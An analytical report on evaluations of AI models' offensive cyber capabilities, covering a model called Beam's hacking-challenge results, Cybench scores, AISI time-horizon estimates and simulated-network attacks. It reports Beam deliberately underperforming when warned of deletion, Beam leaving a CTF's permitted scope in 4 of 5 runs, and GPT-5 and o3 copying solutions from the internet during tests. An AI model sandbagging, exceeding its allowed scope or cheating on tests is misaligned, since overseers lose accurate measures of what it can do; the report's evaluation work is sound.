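The two best models solved 31 of the 50 challenges, and the weakest solved 6. Beam probably solved between 21 and 25, assuming 10 or 11 medium solves and 2 to 5 hard ones. That is 6 to 10 fewer than the best two, and up to 5 of the challenges making up that gap are easy ones.

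Reflection does not state how many attempts each model made at a challenge. If Beam had only one, its 64% on the easy tier (9 of 14) is both an average success rate and an ever-solved rate. If it had several, the 64% is probably an ever-solved rate, which would mean Beam failed the other five challenges on every attempt. Either way, 9 of 14 is not very reliable, although Reflection writes that Beam "reliably handles" routine exploitation.

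### Why did Beam fail easy challenges?

Beam's results fall as the tiers get harder, as expected. Compared with other models, though, it did surprisingly well on the hard tier given its score on the easy one. Suppose a typical rival solves 95% of easy challenges and 25% of hard ones. If a single ability determined every result, and the odds of success rose equally steeply with that ability on every challenge, a model that solved 64% of the easy challenges, as Beam did, would solve only about 3% of the hard ones. It would most likely solve none of the 14 hard challenges, but Beam solved more of them than most of its rivals did.

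Luck could easily account for Beam's second place on the hard tier. If twelve equally able models each had a 25% chance of solving each of the 14 hard challenges, the best would solve six or more about 76% of the time, and the worst would solve one or none about 72% of the time. Reflection found roughly this spread. The models were not in fact equally able, since their totals ranged from 6 to 31, but second place on so few challenges is still weak evidence of Beam's ability on hard ones.

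Beam's failures on the easy challenges are harder to explain by luck. A model that solves 13 of 14 easy challenges on average would solve nine or fewer only about 0.2% of the time. Even among twelve such models, the chance that at least one would do so badly is below 3%. Something about Beam, or about how it interacted with this test, probably caused some of the failures.

Beam may be inconsistent from one attempt to the next. In one of Reflection's biology tests, each model had three attempts at each of ten design tasks. Beam succeeded in 82% of its completed attempts, which placed it 11th of 13 models, but it solved all ten tasks at least once. In a related test, it came 11th on its average score and fifth when Reflection counted only the best of three attempts. If Beam had a 64% chance of solving each easy hacking challenge on any one attempt, it would solve about 13 of the 14 within three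 attempts. However, inconsistency should also have made it fail some hard challenges, so this explanation works only if Beam was lucky or unusually able on the hard tier.

Refusals could have a similar effect. Reflection trained Beam to refuse harmful cyber requests, and in general safety tests Beam complied with only 81.5% of harmless requests. An easy challenge that contains an explicit request for an attack might trigger a refusal more readily than a long technical one. Reflection reports refusal rates for several of its biology tests but not for its cyber test.

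Deliberate underperformance is possible but less likely. Reflection found that Beam sometimes gave wrong answers on purpose after a prompt warned that advanced knowledge would lead to its deletion. A second model monitoring Beam's output could usually detect this. Reflection describes no such threat in the hacking challenges, and a model underperforming on purpose would be unlikely to solve the hard ones.

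A harness fault would have to be specific to Beam, because most other models solved nearly all the easy challenges, apparently with the same harness. Beam should also work with Reflection's software at least as well as rival models do. If a fault had ruined a fixed share of Beam's attempts, it would have lowered the hard score by the same proportion as the easy score.

In Irregular's separate evaluation, as Reflection summarises it, Beam's average success rates on individual tasks ranged from 43% to 60%, depending on the category. If all of Beam's 21 to 25 solves in Reflection's own test were Atomic Challenges, it solved 53% to 63% of them. These results are roughly similar, which makes a fault specific to Mirror less likely if Irregular used a different harness.

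Uneven skills fit the pattern better. Reflection removed exploit collections, malware source code and practical attack guidance from Beam's training data, but trained the model heavily on coding and reasoning. An easy challenge may depend on recognising a well-known trick, while a hard one may depend more on patient analysis of unfamiliar code. The filtering could therefore have hurt performance more on the easy tier. Reflection reports solve rates by challenge type and by difficulty, but testing this idea would require solve rates for each type within each tier.

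The tier labels may also be inaccurate for models, since SOLVE rates difficulty for people. But the labels predicted the other models' results well. If they are wrong for Beam and right for nearly all the others, the explanation is still that Beam has different skills.

Beam's solves on hard challenges deserve as much checking as its failures on easy ones, because a flag counts however the model obtained it. Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems for weaknesses, gave Beam a CTF exercise that it could complete only by leaving the permitted scope, and Beam did so in 4 of 5 runs. It never left the scope when it could win within the rules. Going out of scope would help most on hard challenges, where the intended route is difficult. But five runs is a very small sample, and Reflection reports no such shortcut in Irregular's challenges.

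The most likely explanation is a mix of erratic performance, gaps in the model's knowledge, perhaps some refusals, and some luck on the hard tier. Reading the transcripts of the five failed easy challenges would narrow this down with less effort than any new test.

### The single expert challenge

Reflection concludes that expert-level challenges "remain essentially out of reach" for the models it tested. The test contained one expert challenge, and one model solved it.

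Beam's failure on that challenge shows, with 95% confidence, only that it could solve at most 95% of similar expert challenges. Testing a dozen models on the same challenge barely helps, because evaluators learn how hard that challenge is, but not how hard expert challenges are in general. The one success also matters more than the failures, because attackers can choose which open model to download.

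Irregular's tests of two other open-weight models give better support to Reflection's conclusion. *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports that Kimi K3 made progress on FrontierCyber, the test against real products, but had no verified solves. *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports none for GLM-5.2 either. The hardest work is therefore plausibly still beyond most open models. But these results come from different models on a different kind of task, so we can't infer Beam's success rate on expert challenges from them. If Reflection had included ten expert challenges and Beam had failed them all, the upper bound on that rate would have been 26%.

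### Could the harness explain the unfinished scenarios?

Reflection accepts that a stronger harness could raise Beam's scores considerably. But it thinks the harness is unlikely to explain why the CyScenarioBench challenges remained mostly unsolved, because those challenges are long and complex.

That reason supports the opposite conclusion, because a long attack gives the harness more to do, such as preserving notes and managing the model's working memory, and gains on each step compound. For example, raising the success rate on each of eight steps from 60% to 80% would raise the rate for the whole scenario from under 2% to 17%.

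Reflection's view has better support than the reason it gives. The scenarios were only "mostly" unsolved, so presumably some model completed at least one with Mirror, and the harness did not make the whole suite impossible. Irregular, which knows its tests well, also recorded no completed scenarios in its own evaluation of Beam.

Results from similar models are consistent with this. Help Net Security reported that Beam scored 80.1 and GLM-5.2 scored 81.0 on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a general test of command-line work. Irregular found that GLM-5.2 often completed the early stages of a scenario but never finished one. Kimi K3, which scored 88.3 on the command-line test, was the first open-weight model with a verified scenario solve in Irregular's evaluations.

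Beam therefore probably has a real weakness in long attacks. But Irregular's verdict applies to the model "in its tested form", and neither evaluation shows how much a harness built for attacks would help. Reflection also doesn't report how many attempts hit the 1,000-command limit.

### "Limited" compared with what?

Reflection rates Beam's cyber risk as Limited under its Open Safety Framework. By Reflection's definition, a Limited model does not materially shift the balance between attackers and defenders, or expand the range of threats, "relative to comparable open-weight models". A model is Critical if it would contribute decisively to a severe attack on critical infrastructure or to a broad weakening of defences, and if neither a released open model nor a poorly safeguarded closed one could have made the same contribution.

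The argument for the rating is that attackers already have better options, since the leading open models beat Beam on these challenges, and withholding Beam would not remove those options. Reflection adds that Beam offers little beyond existing tools and that open release helps defenders. Meta reasoned similarly in its *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), which found that its code model posed no frontier risks beyond those already in the AI ecosystem. Meta therefore released the weights.

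This is a reasonable way to decide about one release, but readers can't infer from the rating that Beam is weak. A model that solved 31 of the 50 challenges would also be on a par with released models and could receive the same rating.

The baseline also rises as new open models are released. According to Irregular, every publicly evaluated model scored zero on CyScenarioBench at the end of 2025. Now that Kimi K3 has solved a scenario, the next open model to do so may not count as a new risk. Marshall notes that Meta released Muse Spark Open, which Meta calls the most capable US open-weight model to date, a day before Beam came out. If each developer compares its model with the latest releases, each step may look immaterial even when the change over a year is large. Comparing every new model with the open models available on a fixed date, such as January 2026, would show how much the risk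 had grown.

A model can also have a new ability even if its total is similar to or lower than other models'. To judge what Beam adds, Reflection would need to check whether Beam solved any challenge that no other released model had solved, since even one such solve on a hard challenge would be an addition. This is worth checking because Beam did well on hard challenges and lost ground on easy ones.

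The comparison also leaves out cost. Reflection claims that Beam needs three to four times less computing power than many models of its class, although Help Net Security warns that the estimate is rough and omits several costs. According to a summary in Irregular's *Publications*, a low success rate can still be economically viable through repeated attempts. If Beam succeeded in 20% of attempts and a rival in 30%, but each of Beam's attempts cost a third as much, Beam's cost per success would be half the rival's.

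The comparison should also include the version of the model an attacker would use. Anyone who downloads Beam can train it further to remove its refusals or restore some of the security knowledge that Reflection filtered out. Reflection doesn't describe any cyber test of a model altered this way. If refusals caused all five easy failures, removing them would raise Beam's total to between 26 and 30, much closer to the leaders' 31. If Beam also refused tasks in the higher tiers, removing those refusals could raise the total further.

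On this evidence, the label "Limited" is defensible in Reflection's sense, because Beam is probably not a large step beyond what attackers can already download. Irregular agreed that Beam did not materially alter the cyber threat landscape, and judged that it could give skilled operators limited help with narrow tasks. But in *Assessing Muse Spark 1.1 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, Irregular reached almost the same verdict on a Meta model that notably improved the work of highly skilled practitioners on complex tasks. The same wording can therefore describe models that give attackers quite different amounts of help.

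### What a re-run would settle

Running each challenge ten times would show whether Beam is unable to solve it or just solves it inconsistently. If Beam had a 64% chance of solving an easy challenge on each attempt, the chance of ten failures in a row would be about 3 in 100,000. Ten failures would therefore point to a missing skill, repeated refusals or a fault in the set-up, and the transcripts could show which. Running a version of Beam trained not to refuse would directly test whether refusals were the cause.

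Reflection could measure the effect of the harness by running Beam and a strong rival, such as Kimi K3, with both Mirror and a harness built for security work. If only Beam improved on the easy tier, Mirror probably caused its failures there. If neither model did better on the long scenarios, that would directly support Reflection's judgement about the harness. If Beam failed ten attempts at each of the ten scenarios, the 95% upper bound on its average success rate for that set would be 3%, but the bound on the share of other, similar scenarios it could solve would still be 26%.

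AISI has tested GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro on its own narrow tasks, which have four difficulty levels. Running Beam on the same tasks would show whether Beam's odd profile also appears outside Irregular's suite.

Settling the question about expert challenges would require more expert challenges, not more attempts. More precise scores also cannot determine how large a change counts as material or which released models belong in the baseline. Reflection would have to decide both before the re-run, so that the results could not influence its choices.

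## Difficulty measured in human time: Cybench and AISI's task suite

A hard tier can contain one challenge that takes an expert an hour and another that takes several days, yet both count equally toward the tier's solve rate. If evaluators know how long people take to solve each challenge, they can estimate the task length at which a model begins to fail. The public benchmark Cybench gives these times for 40 competition challenges, and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has collected or estimated them for its own private tasks.

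### Cybench's 11-minute ceiling

*Cybench* (Zhang, Perry and colleagues, 2024), built at Stanford, takes its challenges from competitions held between 2022 and 2024. It rates difficulty by first solve time, which ranges from 2 minutes to 24 hours and 54 minutes. The researchers also wrote a solution script for every challenge, so a failure cannot mean that the task was impossible.

Cybench gave eight models one attempt at each of its 40 challenges, with at most 15 steps per attempt. The best model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, solved 7 (17.5%). No model solved a challenge with a first solve time above 11 minutes, while 73% of the challenges at or below that time were solved by at least one model.

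The 11-minute figure is the longest first solve time among the challenges any model solved. It doesn't mean that models could reliably solve challenges of that length. According to the paper's introduction, most attempts at challenges of up to 11 minutes succeeded, but the paper's results contradict this. The eight models recorded 31 solves in total. For the 73% share to be right, there must have been at least 11 challenges in that range. That makes at least 88 attempts, so the average success rate was at most 35%.

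The harness also restricted the model to seeing only its last three steps and reading 6,000 tokens at a time. When the researchers broke the challenges into guiding questions, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with three attempts and a more flexible terminal, solved one that had taken the first human team 2 hours and 3 minutes. Without the guiding questions, but with the same terminal and number of attempts, it still solved none that had taken the first human team longer than 11 minutes. The 11-minute ceiling therefore reflected difficulty in finding a route to the flag at least as much as difficulty in carrying out the steps.

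### From 10% to 82%, then saturation

The best Cybench score rose from 10% in early 2024 to 82% in November 2025, according to Irregular. Most models stayed below 25% through late 2024. TakeOverBench, a website that copies scores from the official leaderboard, lists 38% for Claude Opus 4.1 in August 2025 and 55% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 in late September. By these figures, more than half of the rise came in about the last four months.

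The scores come from tests run under different conditions. Irregular notes that some cover only part of the benchmark and come from developers' own reports. Even the same model can score differently when different groups test it. Zhang and colleagues measured 10% for OpenAI's o1-preview, but Princeton's Cybench leaderboard lists it at 20%.

Contamination is also a problem, because the challenges and their solutions are public. Irregular says some older models' scores in its chart are lower than first reported because of a correction for contamination, but it doesn't say how much lower. NIST read the logs of its own Cybench runs to look for more direct cheating, and found three cases in which GPT-5 had taken a solution from the internet and one in which o3 had. Removing GPT-5's three cases would lower its ever-solved rate by at most 7.5 percentage points, even if each involved a different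 challenge.

Logs cannot be used to detect everything a model memorised in training, so the remaining effect of contamination is unknown. But scores on Irregular's private hard tier also rose sharply during 2025, so contamination is unlikely to explain most of the rise on Cybench.

Cybench can no longer distinguish between the strongest models. Notes by hugobowne on Anthropic's report about Claude Mythos Preview give average success rates of 89% for Claude Opus 4.5 and 100% for both Claude Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview. Anthropic ran only 35 of the 40 challenges because of infrastructure constraints, so a perfect score guarantees only 87.5% on the full set. AI World, a news site, instead describes the Opus 4.6 result as pass@30, which would make it much weaker because one success in 30 attempts would count as solving a challenge.

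Other evaluators still record failures. In *CT0* (2026), a paper about a small security model, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved 27 of 33 challenges within three attempts, with limits of 300 interactions and $40 per challenge. *CT0* concludes that whole-challenge scores no longer distinguish the best models from one another, and it evaluates its own small model on 171 guided subtasks. The strongest comparison model scored 56.1% on those subtasks, low enough for differences between models to show.

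Weaker models can still score low on Cybench. In Meta's *Code World Model Preparedness Report*, four open-weight models solved 17% to 27% of the challenges with ten attempts at each. These scores are evidence about those four models only, because the best models had passed 80% by November 2025, though Meta took them as a sign of the current limits of frontier models.

### Fitting a time horizon

Cybench's "longest challenge solved" depends on a single success, and its overall solve rate depends on how many long challenges the builders included. A time horizon uses every result. The method comes from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, which first applied it to software tasks. It takes these steps:

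1. Give each task a human time, *t*, and convert it to a logarithm, so that going from 10 to 20 minutes counts as much as going from 5 to 10 hours.
2. Run the model on every task and record successes and failures.
3. Find the S-shaped logistic curve that makes those results most probable.
4. Read off the human time at which the curve crosses 50%, 80% or another chosen success rate.

The curve has the same form as an item response curve, but measured human time replaces estimated difficulty:

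*p* = 1/(1 + exp(−*β*(log₂ *h* − log₂ *t*)))

Here *p* is the chance of success, *h* is the 50% time horizon and *β* is the steepness of the curve. The 80% horizon is *h* × 2^(−1.386/*β*), so the steeper the curve, the closer the two horizons are.

Suppose two models each attempt 50 tasks once, ten at each of five lengths, with these invented results:

| Human time | Model A solves | Model A's fitted curve | Model B solves | Model B's fitted curve |
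|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 minutes | 10 of 10 | 97% | 8 of 10 | 81% |
| 16 minutes | 8 of 10 | 86% | 7 of 10 | 68% |
| 64 minutes | 5 of 10 | 50% | 5 of 10 | 50% |
| 4.3 hours | 2 of 10 | 14% | 3 of 10 | 32% |
| 17 hours | 0 of 10 | 3% | 2 of 10 | 19% |

Both models solve 25 of the 50 tasks and have a 50% horizon of 64 minutes. But model A's curve has a steepness of 0.89 and model B's only 0.37, so model A's 80% horizon is 22 minutes, while model B's is less than 5. Model A is the better choice for someone who needs a reliable model, though model B is more likely to finish a very long task.

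Suppose the evaluator adds 50 more 17-hour tasks and model A fails them all. Its overall solve rate falls from 50% to 25%, but its 50% horizon falls only from 64 to 59 minutes, because the curve already predicted failure on nearly all the new tasks. Twenty failures on 4-minute tasks would have lowered the horizon far more. The more unexpected a failure is, the more it shifts the fitted curve, which is why the horizon makes better use of hard-task failures than one overall rate does.

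The fit still needs some successes, because failures alone only set an upper limit on the horizon.

### AISI's doubling times

AISI's narrow suite tests individual skills, such as reverse engineering and web exploitation, in self-contained environments. Human experts have completed timed runs of more than a third of the tasks, and AISI uses expert estimates for the rest. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026) focuses on the 80% horizon, which was 16 minutes for Claude Sonnet 4.5 with a budget of 2.5 million tokens.

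To measure the pace of progress, AISI fits an exponential curve to the horizons of the most capable models at each point in time. If the horizon doubles every *d* months, it grows by a factor of 2^(12/*d*) each year:

| Date of AISI's estimate | Doubling time | Growth in a year |
|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | 8 months | 2.8 times |
| February 2026 | 4.7 months | 5.9 times |

The second estimate covers models since late 2024 and does not depend heavily on any one of them, since leaving out a single model gives a doubling time between 4.1 and 5.0 months. AISI also calculated a doubling time of 4.2 months from METR's results on software tasks over the same period. But the fit used few models, and the estimate fell by about 40% in three months, so neither figure is reliable enough for a long forecast.

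Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did much better than both trends predicted. The suite has six tasks that take a person at least eight hours, and the longest takes 12. Mythos Preview completed all six on every attempt, and GPT-5.5 did the same on five.

If time horizons doubled every 4.7 months, growing from Sonnet 4.5's 16 minutes to eight hours would take about 23 months. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview a little over six months after releasing Sonnet 4.5. This comparison makes the evidence look more precise than it is, because solving six out of six tasks shows with 95% confidence only that a model could solve at least 61% of similar tasks. AISI says it is unclear whether the two models are an isolated jump or the start of a faster trend.

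### When a model stops failing

A time horizon is the task length, measured in human time, at which a model's success rate falls to a chosen level, so it cannot be calculated if success never falls that far. When success barely falls that far, one or two failures can determine the estimate.

Suppose a third model solves 48 of the 50 invented tasks. If it fails one 64-minute task and one 17-hour task, the best-fitting curve is so shallow that it crosses 50% at about 3,700 hours. If it fails two 17-hour tasks instead, the best-fitting curve drops almost vertically at 17 hours. Moving a single failure changes the estimated horizon by a factor of more than 200. If the model solves all 50 tasks, there is no finite estimate.

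AISI keeps its 2.5-million-token cap partly to avoid this and partly to test old and new models under the same conditions. It acknowledges that the cap and its simple harness lead it to underestimate what the models can do.

The 2.5-million-token cap itself causes some failures. When AISI removed it, GPT-5.5 solved the sixth long task on every attempt, so its earlier failures showed only that it couldn't solve the task reliably within the cap. The capped horizon is acceptable for measuring progress under fixed conditions, but using it to rule out a capability would be a mistake. Like any small fixed budget, the cap may also understate progress.

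Mythos Preview's results showed that the cap only postpones saturation. AISI is developing harder tests and will need a reasonable number of long tasks. Even if a model solved every task, AISI would need 14 of a given length to show with 95% confidence that the model could solve at least 80% of similar tasks.

### Lyptus Research's independent estimate

Lyptus Research, a non-profit group in Australia, has measured time horizons in hacking separately from AISI. Its work grew out of a study by one of its researchers, *ai task length horizons in offensive cybersecurity* (Peters, 2025), which applied METR's method to five sets of cyber tasks and found that time horizons doubled about every five months. The best models at the time had a 50% horizon of only six minutes.

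Peters's follow-up post, *extending cyber task horizons* (2025), lists weaknesses of the study, including that each model had a single attempt. In a discussion of the first study, he agreed that first solve times, his main basis for estimating how long other hacking challenges take, reflect the fastest team rather than a typical expert. If people usually take longer than the times in the data, the horizons are too short.

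The larger study by Peters and his colleagues, with ten security professionals and 291 tasks, found that the horizon had doubled every 9.8 months since 2019 and every 5.7 months since 2024, according to The Decoder. With two million tokens per task, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex had 50% horizons of about three hours.

Going from six minutes to three hours takes about five doublings, or more than two years at either study's pace. The studies came out less than a year apart, so much of the difference probably comes from the change in tasks and human times. The doubling times agree much better, at about 5 and 5.7 months. This makes sense because if every human time is too short by the same factor, every model's horizon is too, and the growth rate doesn't change.

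The Lyptus estimate is also close to AISI's 4.7 months, even though the two studies used different tasks and success thresholds. This agreement is useful evidence of rapid growth, though both groups used METR's method and many of the same models would have been at the frontier in each study.

GPT-5.3 Codex's horizon rose from 3.1 to 10.5 hours with five times as many tokens. On Lyptus's trend, new models would take about ten months to produce an increase that large. But *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons*, an unsigned summary of the study, describes the larger-budget run as a re-run of the model's failures. If Lyptus kept the original successes and repeated only the failures, the model got a second attempt at those tasks as well as more tokens.

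If model A in the invented example had a second independent attempt at every task it failed, with the same token budget, its 50% horizon would roughly double, from 64 to 127 minutes. Real attempts at the same task are not fully independent, so the effect of retrying on GPT-5.3 Codex may have been smaller. To isolate the effect of the token budget, Lyptus would need to also rerun the tasks the model solved, or rerun the failed ones at two million tokens.

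### Turning tier results into months

In July 2026, AISI used its narrow suite to estimate how far open-weight models trail the best closed ones. It compared average success rates on 70 tasks in four tiers, which it defines by the experience a person would need:

| Tier | Experience | Tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Technical non-expert | technical background, little security experience | 18 |
| Apprentice | 1 to 3 years in security | 25 |
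| Practitioner | 3 to 10 years | 19 |
| Expert | 10 years or more | 8 |

For each open model, AISI found an earlier closed model with similar results and counted the months between their releases. GLM-5.2, from June 2026, performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, both from February, so its lag was four months. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older. On AISI's simulated networks, GLM-5.2 was closer to Opus 4.5, a lag of just under seven months. From these results, AISI put the overall gap at 4 to 7 months, compared with 6 to 10 months for open models released from January to September 2025.

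AISI found that GLM-5.2 matched its closed counterparts at all four difficulty levels. This is more convincing than a match on average, because two models with nearly equal averages could still differ widely on the few expert tasks. AISI also arrived at the same comparison models when it used all 96 tasks and 50 million tokens.

Measuring the gap in months avoids having to interpret a percentage point, which means something different in each tier. But the measure moves in steps because it depends on when developers release models. Matching GLM-5.2 with Opus 4.5 instead of Opus 4.6 on the narrow tasks would have added about three months to its lag. The reported narrowing of the gap is only two or three months, so release dates could explain part of it.

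The lag does not indicate how long open models will take to match the newest closed ones. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 appeared in April, and GLM-5.2 had not caught up with either by June. AISI warns that its result does not predict whether open models will make the same jump as those two models.

Lyptus found that open models trailed closed ones by about 5.7 months, which is also its estimate of how long horizons take to double. The best open model's horizon would therefore have been about half that of the best closed model.

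Models with equal success rates can also differ in cost, which a lag based on average success rates does not take into account. On tasks that Opus 4.5 and DeepSeek V4-Pro both solved every time, Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task and DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28. An attacker could make about 45 attempts with DeepSeek V4-Pro for the price of one with Opus 4.5.

### How well does human time predict difficulty for models?

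AISI calls time horizons "inexact predictors of performance" because models fail some tasks that people finish quickly and complete others that people find hard. In AISI's own results, the tasks that took people longest were not the ones Mythos Preview failed most often. It succeeded in 73% of attempts at expert-tier tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025, with up to 50 million tokens. On the six tasks that took people longest, it succeeded in every attempt with a twentieth of that budget. AISI tested two versions of Mythos Preview, which may account for part of the difference.

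A task can take a person a long time because it requires a rare insight or because it involves a lot of routine work. The routine work may be easy for a model that reads quickly. The relationship between human time and difficulty for models could therefore change as models improve in some skills faster than others.

The human times also contain errors. For the 17 Cybench challenges from Hack The Box, the researchers had no record of when any team started a particular challenge, so they measured from the start of the competition to the earliest finish among the eight teams that solved everything. The recorded time is too long if that team worked on other challenges first. But the winner among thousands of teams is likely to be much faster than an ordinary professional, which would make the time too short. The 52-minute time for one challenge depends partly on a guess about when the organisers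 released it, and that challenge was GPT-4o's longest guided solve in a single attempt.

Timing more people would help, but it is expensive. *BRIDGE* (2026), a paper on predicting human completion times from models' results, includes a prompt for a language model to estimate how many minutes an experienced researcher would need to solve a Cybench challenge. Such estimates are cheap, but if they reflect what models find difficult, using them to measure models would be partly circular.

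Readers can use the fitted curve to check the objection. If human time had no relation to a model's success, the curve would be flat and the horizon meaningless. If the relation is weak, the curve is shallow, like model B's, and the 50% and 80% horizons are far apart. Readers can see how well human time predicted a model's results when evaluators publish the curve's steepness or the success rate at each task length.

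In 2024, human first solve time on Cybench was strongly related to difficulty for models. If it had been irrelevant, the 31 solves would have been spread across the whole range of times instead of stopping at 11 minutes. Still, 27% of the challenges below that limit remained unsolved by any model.

Errors in estimated human time distort trends most when they grow with task length. Suppose a time horizon appears to rise from 15 minutes to 8 hours in 20 months, which is five doublings at four months each. If the tasks rated at 8 hours take people only 4 hours, there were four doublings and each took five months. AISI has few timed human runs for its six longest tasks, so this error is possible in the part of the scale that now matters most.

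SOLVE scores and tiers based on years of experience also describe difficulty for people, so replacing human time with either would not solve the problem. Evaluators could estimate difficulty from models' results alone, which would probably predict those results better, but the scale would have no units outside the test. With an estimate in hours, a company or government can at least judge roughly how much skilled labour a model could replace on tasks like those in the suite.

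## AISI's simulated networks: partial progress, then complete success

AISI's narrow tasks test one skill at a time, but a real intruder has to combine many skills over hours or days. AISI tests this combination with cyber ranges, simulated computer networks where a model must carry out a whole attack. Before April 2026, no model had completed one. By December, two OpenAI models had completed AISI's hardest range in every run that finished. On the earlier ranges, AISI also recorded how far each failed attempt got, so its results show partial progress during the period when the completion rate was zero.

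### How AISI scores an unfinished attack

*Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* (Ghanem, 2025) explained that the institute was moving from public CTFs to its own ranges because the CTFs were too simple and unrealistic, and rarely included the monitoring that a real attacker has to avoid.

By early 2026, AISI had two ranges. The Last Ones simulates a 32-step attack on a company network, from gathering information to taking over the whole network. Cooling Tower simulates a 7-step attack on an industrial control system. In both, the model starts with access to the network, so neither range tests whether it could break in.

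AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* estimates that The Last Ones would take a human expert 20 hours. AISI's earlier study of the two ranges, *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, put it at 14 hours.

A run's score on The Last Ones is the share of the 32 steps that the model completed. AISI's charts also mark nine larger milestones, the last of which is full control of the network. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) explains that the model learns only whether it has finished the whole attack. The evaluator can therefore measure partial progress without giving the model hints.

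### Seven models and no completed attack

AISI's study of the two ranges compared seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026. With 10 million tokens per run, the average number of steps completed on The Last Ones rose from 1.7 for GPT-4o, the oldest model, to 9.8 for Claude Opus 4.6, the newest. Raising the budget to 100 million tokens increased the number of steps by up to 59%.

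That 59% gain is relative, so it would raise Opus 4.6's 9.8 steps to 15.6, close to the average of 16 that AISI later reported for the model at 100 million tokens. Ten times as many tokens therefore added about six steps for Opus 4.6, or three-quarters of the gain from eighteen months of new models.

None of the seven models completed the attack, and the best run stopped after 22 steps. If AISI had recorded only completions, GPT-4o and Opus 4.6 would both have scored zero. Counting steps removed this floor effect and showed that the models were improving.

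The step count can make a model look closer to finishing than it is, though. The best run completed 22 of the 32 steps (69%), but by the study's estimate those steps would take an expert only 6 of the 14 hours needed for all 32 (43%). That averages about 16 minutes for each completed step and about 48 minutes for each of the remaining ten.

The zero also depended on the budget. McFadyen and colleagues measured how quickly scores were still rising when the tokens ran out. They counted a model as having plateaued if, at that pace, a tenfold larger budget would add less than one percentage point, or about a third of a step. Of the five models they examined on The Last Ones, three were still improving at 100 million tokens, including Opus 4.6. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had plateaued at a low score, so a bigger budget would probably not have helped it much.

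Even for Opus 4.6, finishing by increasing the token budget alone looked expensive. If each tenfold increase kept adding about six steps, its average would reach all 32 steps at roughly 38 billion tokens. The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance* prices a 100-million-token run with Opus 4.6 at about $85, so a 38-billion-token run would cost about $32,000.

On Cooling Tower, the most recent models in the study completed an average of 1.2 to 1.4 of the 7 steps, and no run got past the third.

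### The first completions

In April 2026, AISI reported that Claude Mythos Preview had completed The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts. It averaged 22 steps across all ten, so the seven failed attempts must have averaged about 18.

Mythos Preview did not complete Cooling Tower. AISI warned that this didn't necessarily show a weakness at attacking industrial systems, because the model got stuck in the range's ordinary IT sections. A reader who saw only "not solved" could easily have drawn the wrong conclusion about which skill the model lacked.

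AISI then received a later checkpoint (saved version) of the same model. By May, this checkpoint had completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10.

Sources give two different completion rates for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. AISI's first report on the model, which Willison (2026) linked to on 30 April, gave 2 completions in 10 attempts, according to ypyl's (2026) summary, *AISI Evaluates OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Cyber Capabilities*. In May, AISI gave 3 in 10 without explaining the change. The second figure may come from a different version of the model, since The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* describes AISI's chart as showing "GPT-5.5-Cyber".

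| AISI report | Model | The Last Ones | Cooling Tower |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | Mythos Preview, first checkpoint | 3 of 10 | not solved |
| 30 April | GPT-5.5 | 2 of 10 | not solved |
| May | Mythos Preview, newer checkpoint | 6 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| May | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | not solved |

Chance could easily explain the rise from 3 to 6 completions (Fisher's exact test, *p* = 0.37). The 95% interval for the success rate is 7% to 65% for the first checkpoint and 26% to 88% for the newer one. AISI would need more than 40 runs of each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference between success rates of 30% and 60%. At Opus 4.6's price, 84 runs would cost about $7,000. The Decoder reports that, according to Anthropic, Mythos Preview could cost five times as much as an Opus model, which would bring the total to about $36,000.

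The Cooling Tower result is better evidence that the newer checkpoint could do something new. Its three completions show that it can sometimes finish the range, but the first checkpoint might also have been able to. If the first checkpoint also had ten attempts, the *p*-value for the difference is 0.21.

### Multiplying thirty-two steps

Steady improvement at each step could explain the rapid rise on Irregular's hard tier, and over 32 steps it makes the completion rate rise even more suddenly. Suppose a model has the same chance *p* of completing each of 32 steps, the steps are independent, and the run ends at the first failure. The model's chance of finishing is *p*^32, and it completes *p*(1 − *p*^32)/(1 − *p*) steps on average.

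| Success rate on each step | Average steps completed | Runs that finish |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 4.0 | 0.1% |
| 90% | 8.7 | 3% |
| 95% | 15.3 | 19% |
| 98% | 23.3 | 52% |
| 99% | 27.2 | 72% |

Raising the per-step success rate from 80% to 90% more than doubles the average number of steps completed but adds only three percentage points to the completion rate. Raising it from 90% to 98% adds 49 points. A model with a 90% per-step success rate would have a 71% chance of completing none of ten runs.

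The same formula can turn AISI's step averages into estimates of how often each model should have finished:

| Model | Tokens per run | Average steps | Implied success per step | Implied completion rate | Actual completions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 10 million | 1.7 | 63.0% | below one in a million | none |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 10 million | 9.8 | 91.2% | 5% | none |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100 million | 16 | 95.3% | 22% | 0 of 10 |
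| Mythos Preview, first checkpoint | 100 million | 22 | 97.6% | 46% | 3 of 10 |

By this estimate, Opus 4.6 was already close to finishing the range with the larger budget. An evaluator who knew the average number of steps it completed could have warned that full completions might come soon. Mythos Preview achieved them two months after Opus 4.6 came out.

However, these estimates are somewhat too high. They imply that Opus 4.6 should have finished about two of its ten runs and Mythos Preview between four and five. Chance could explain either shortfall, but it is less likely to explain why no run in the study got past step 22. If all steps were equally difficult, about a third of Opus 4.6's runs at 100 million tokens should have done so. The last ten steps were probably harder, as their longer estimated times suggest.

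### When steps are not independent

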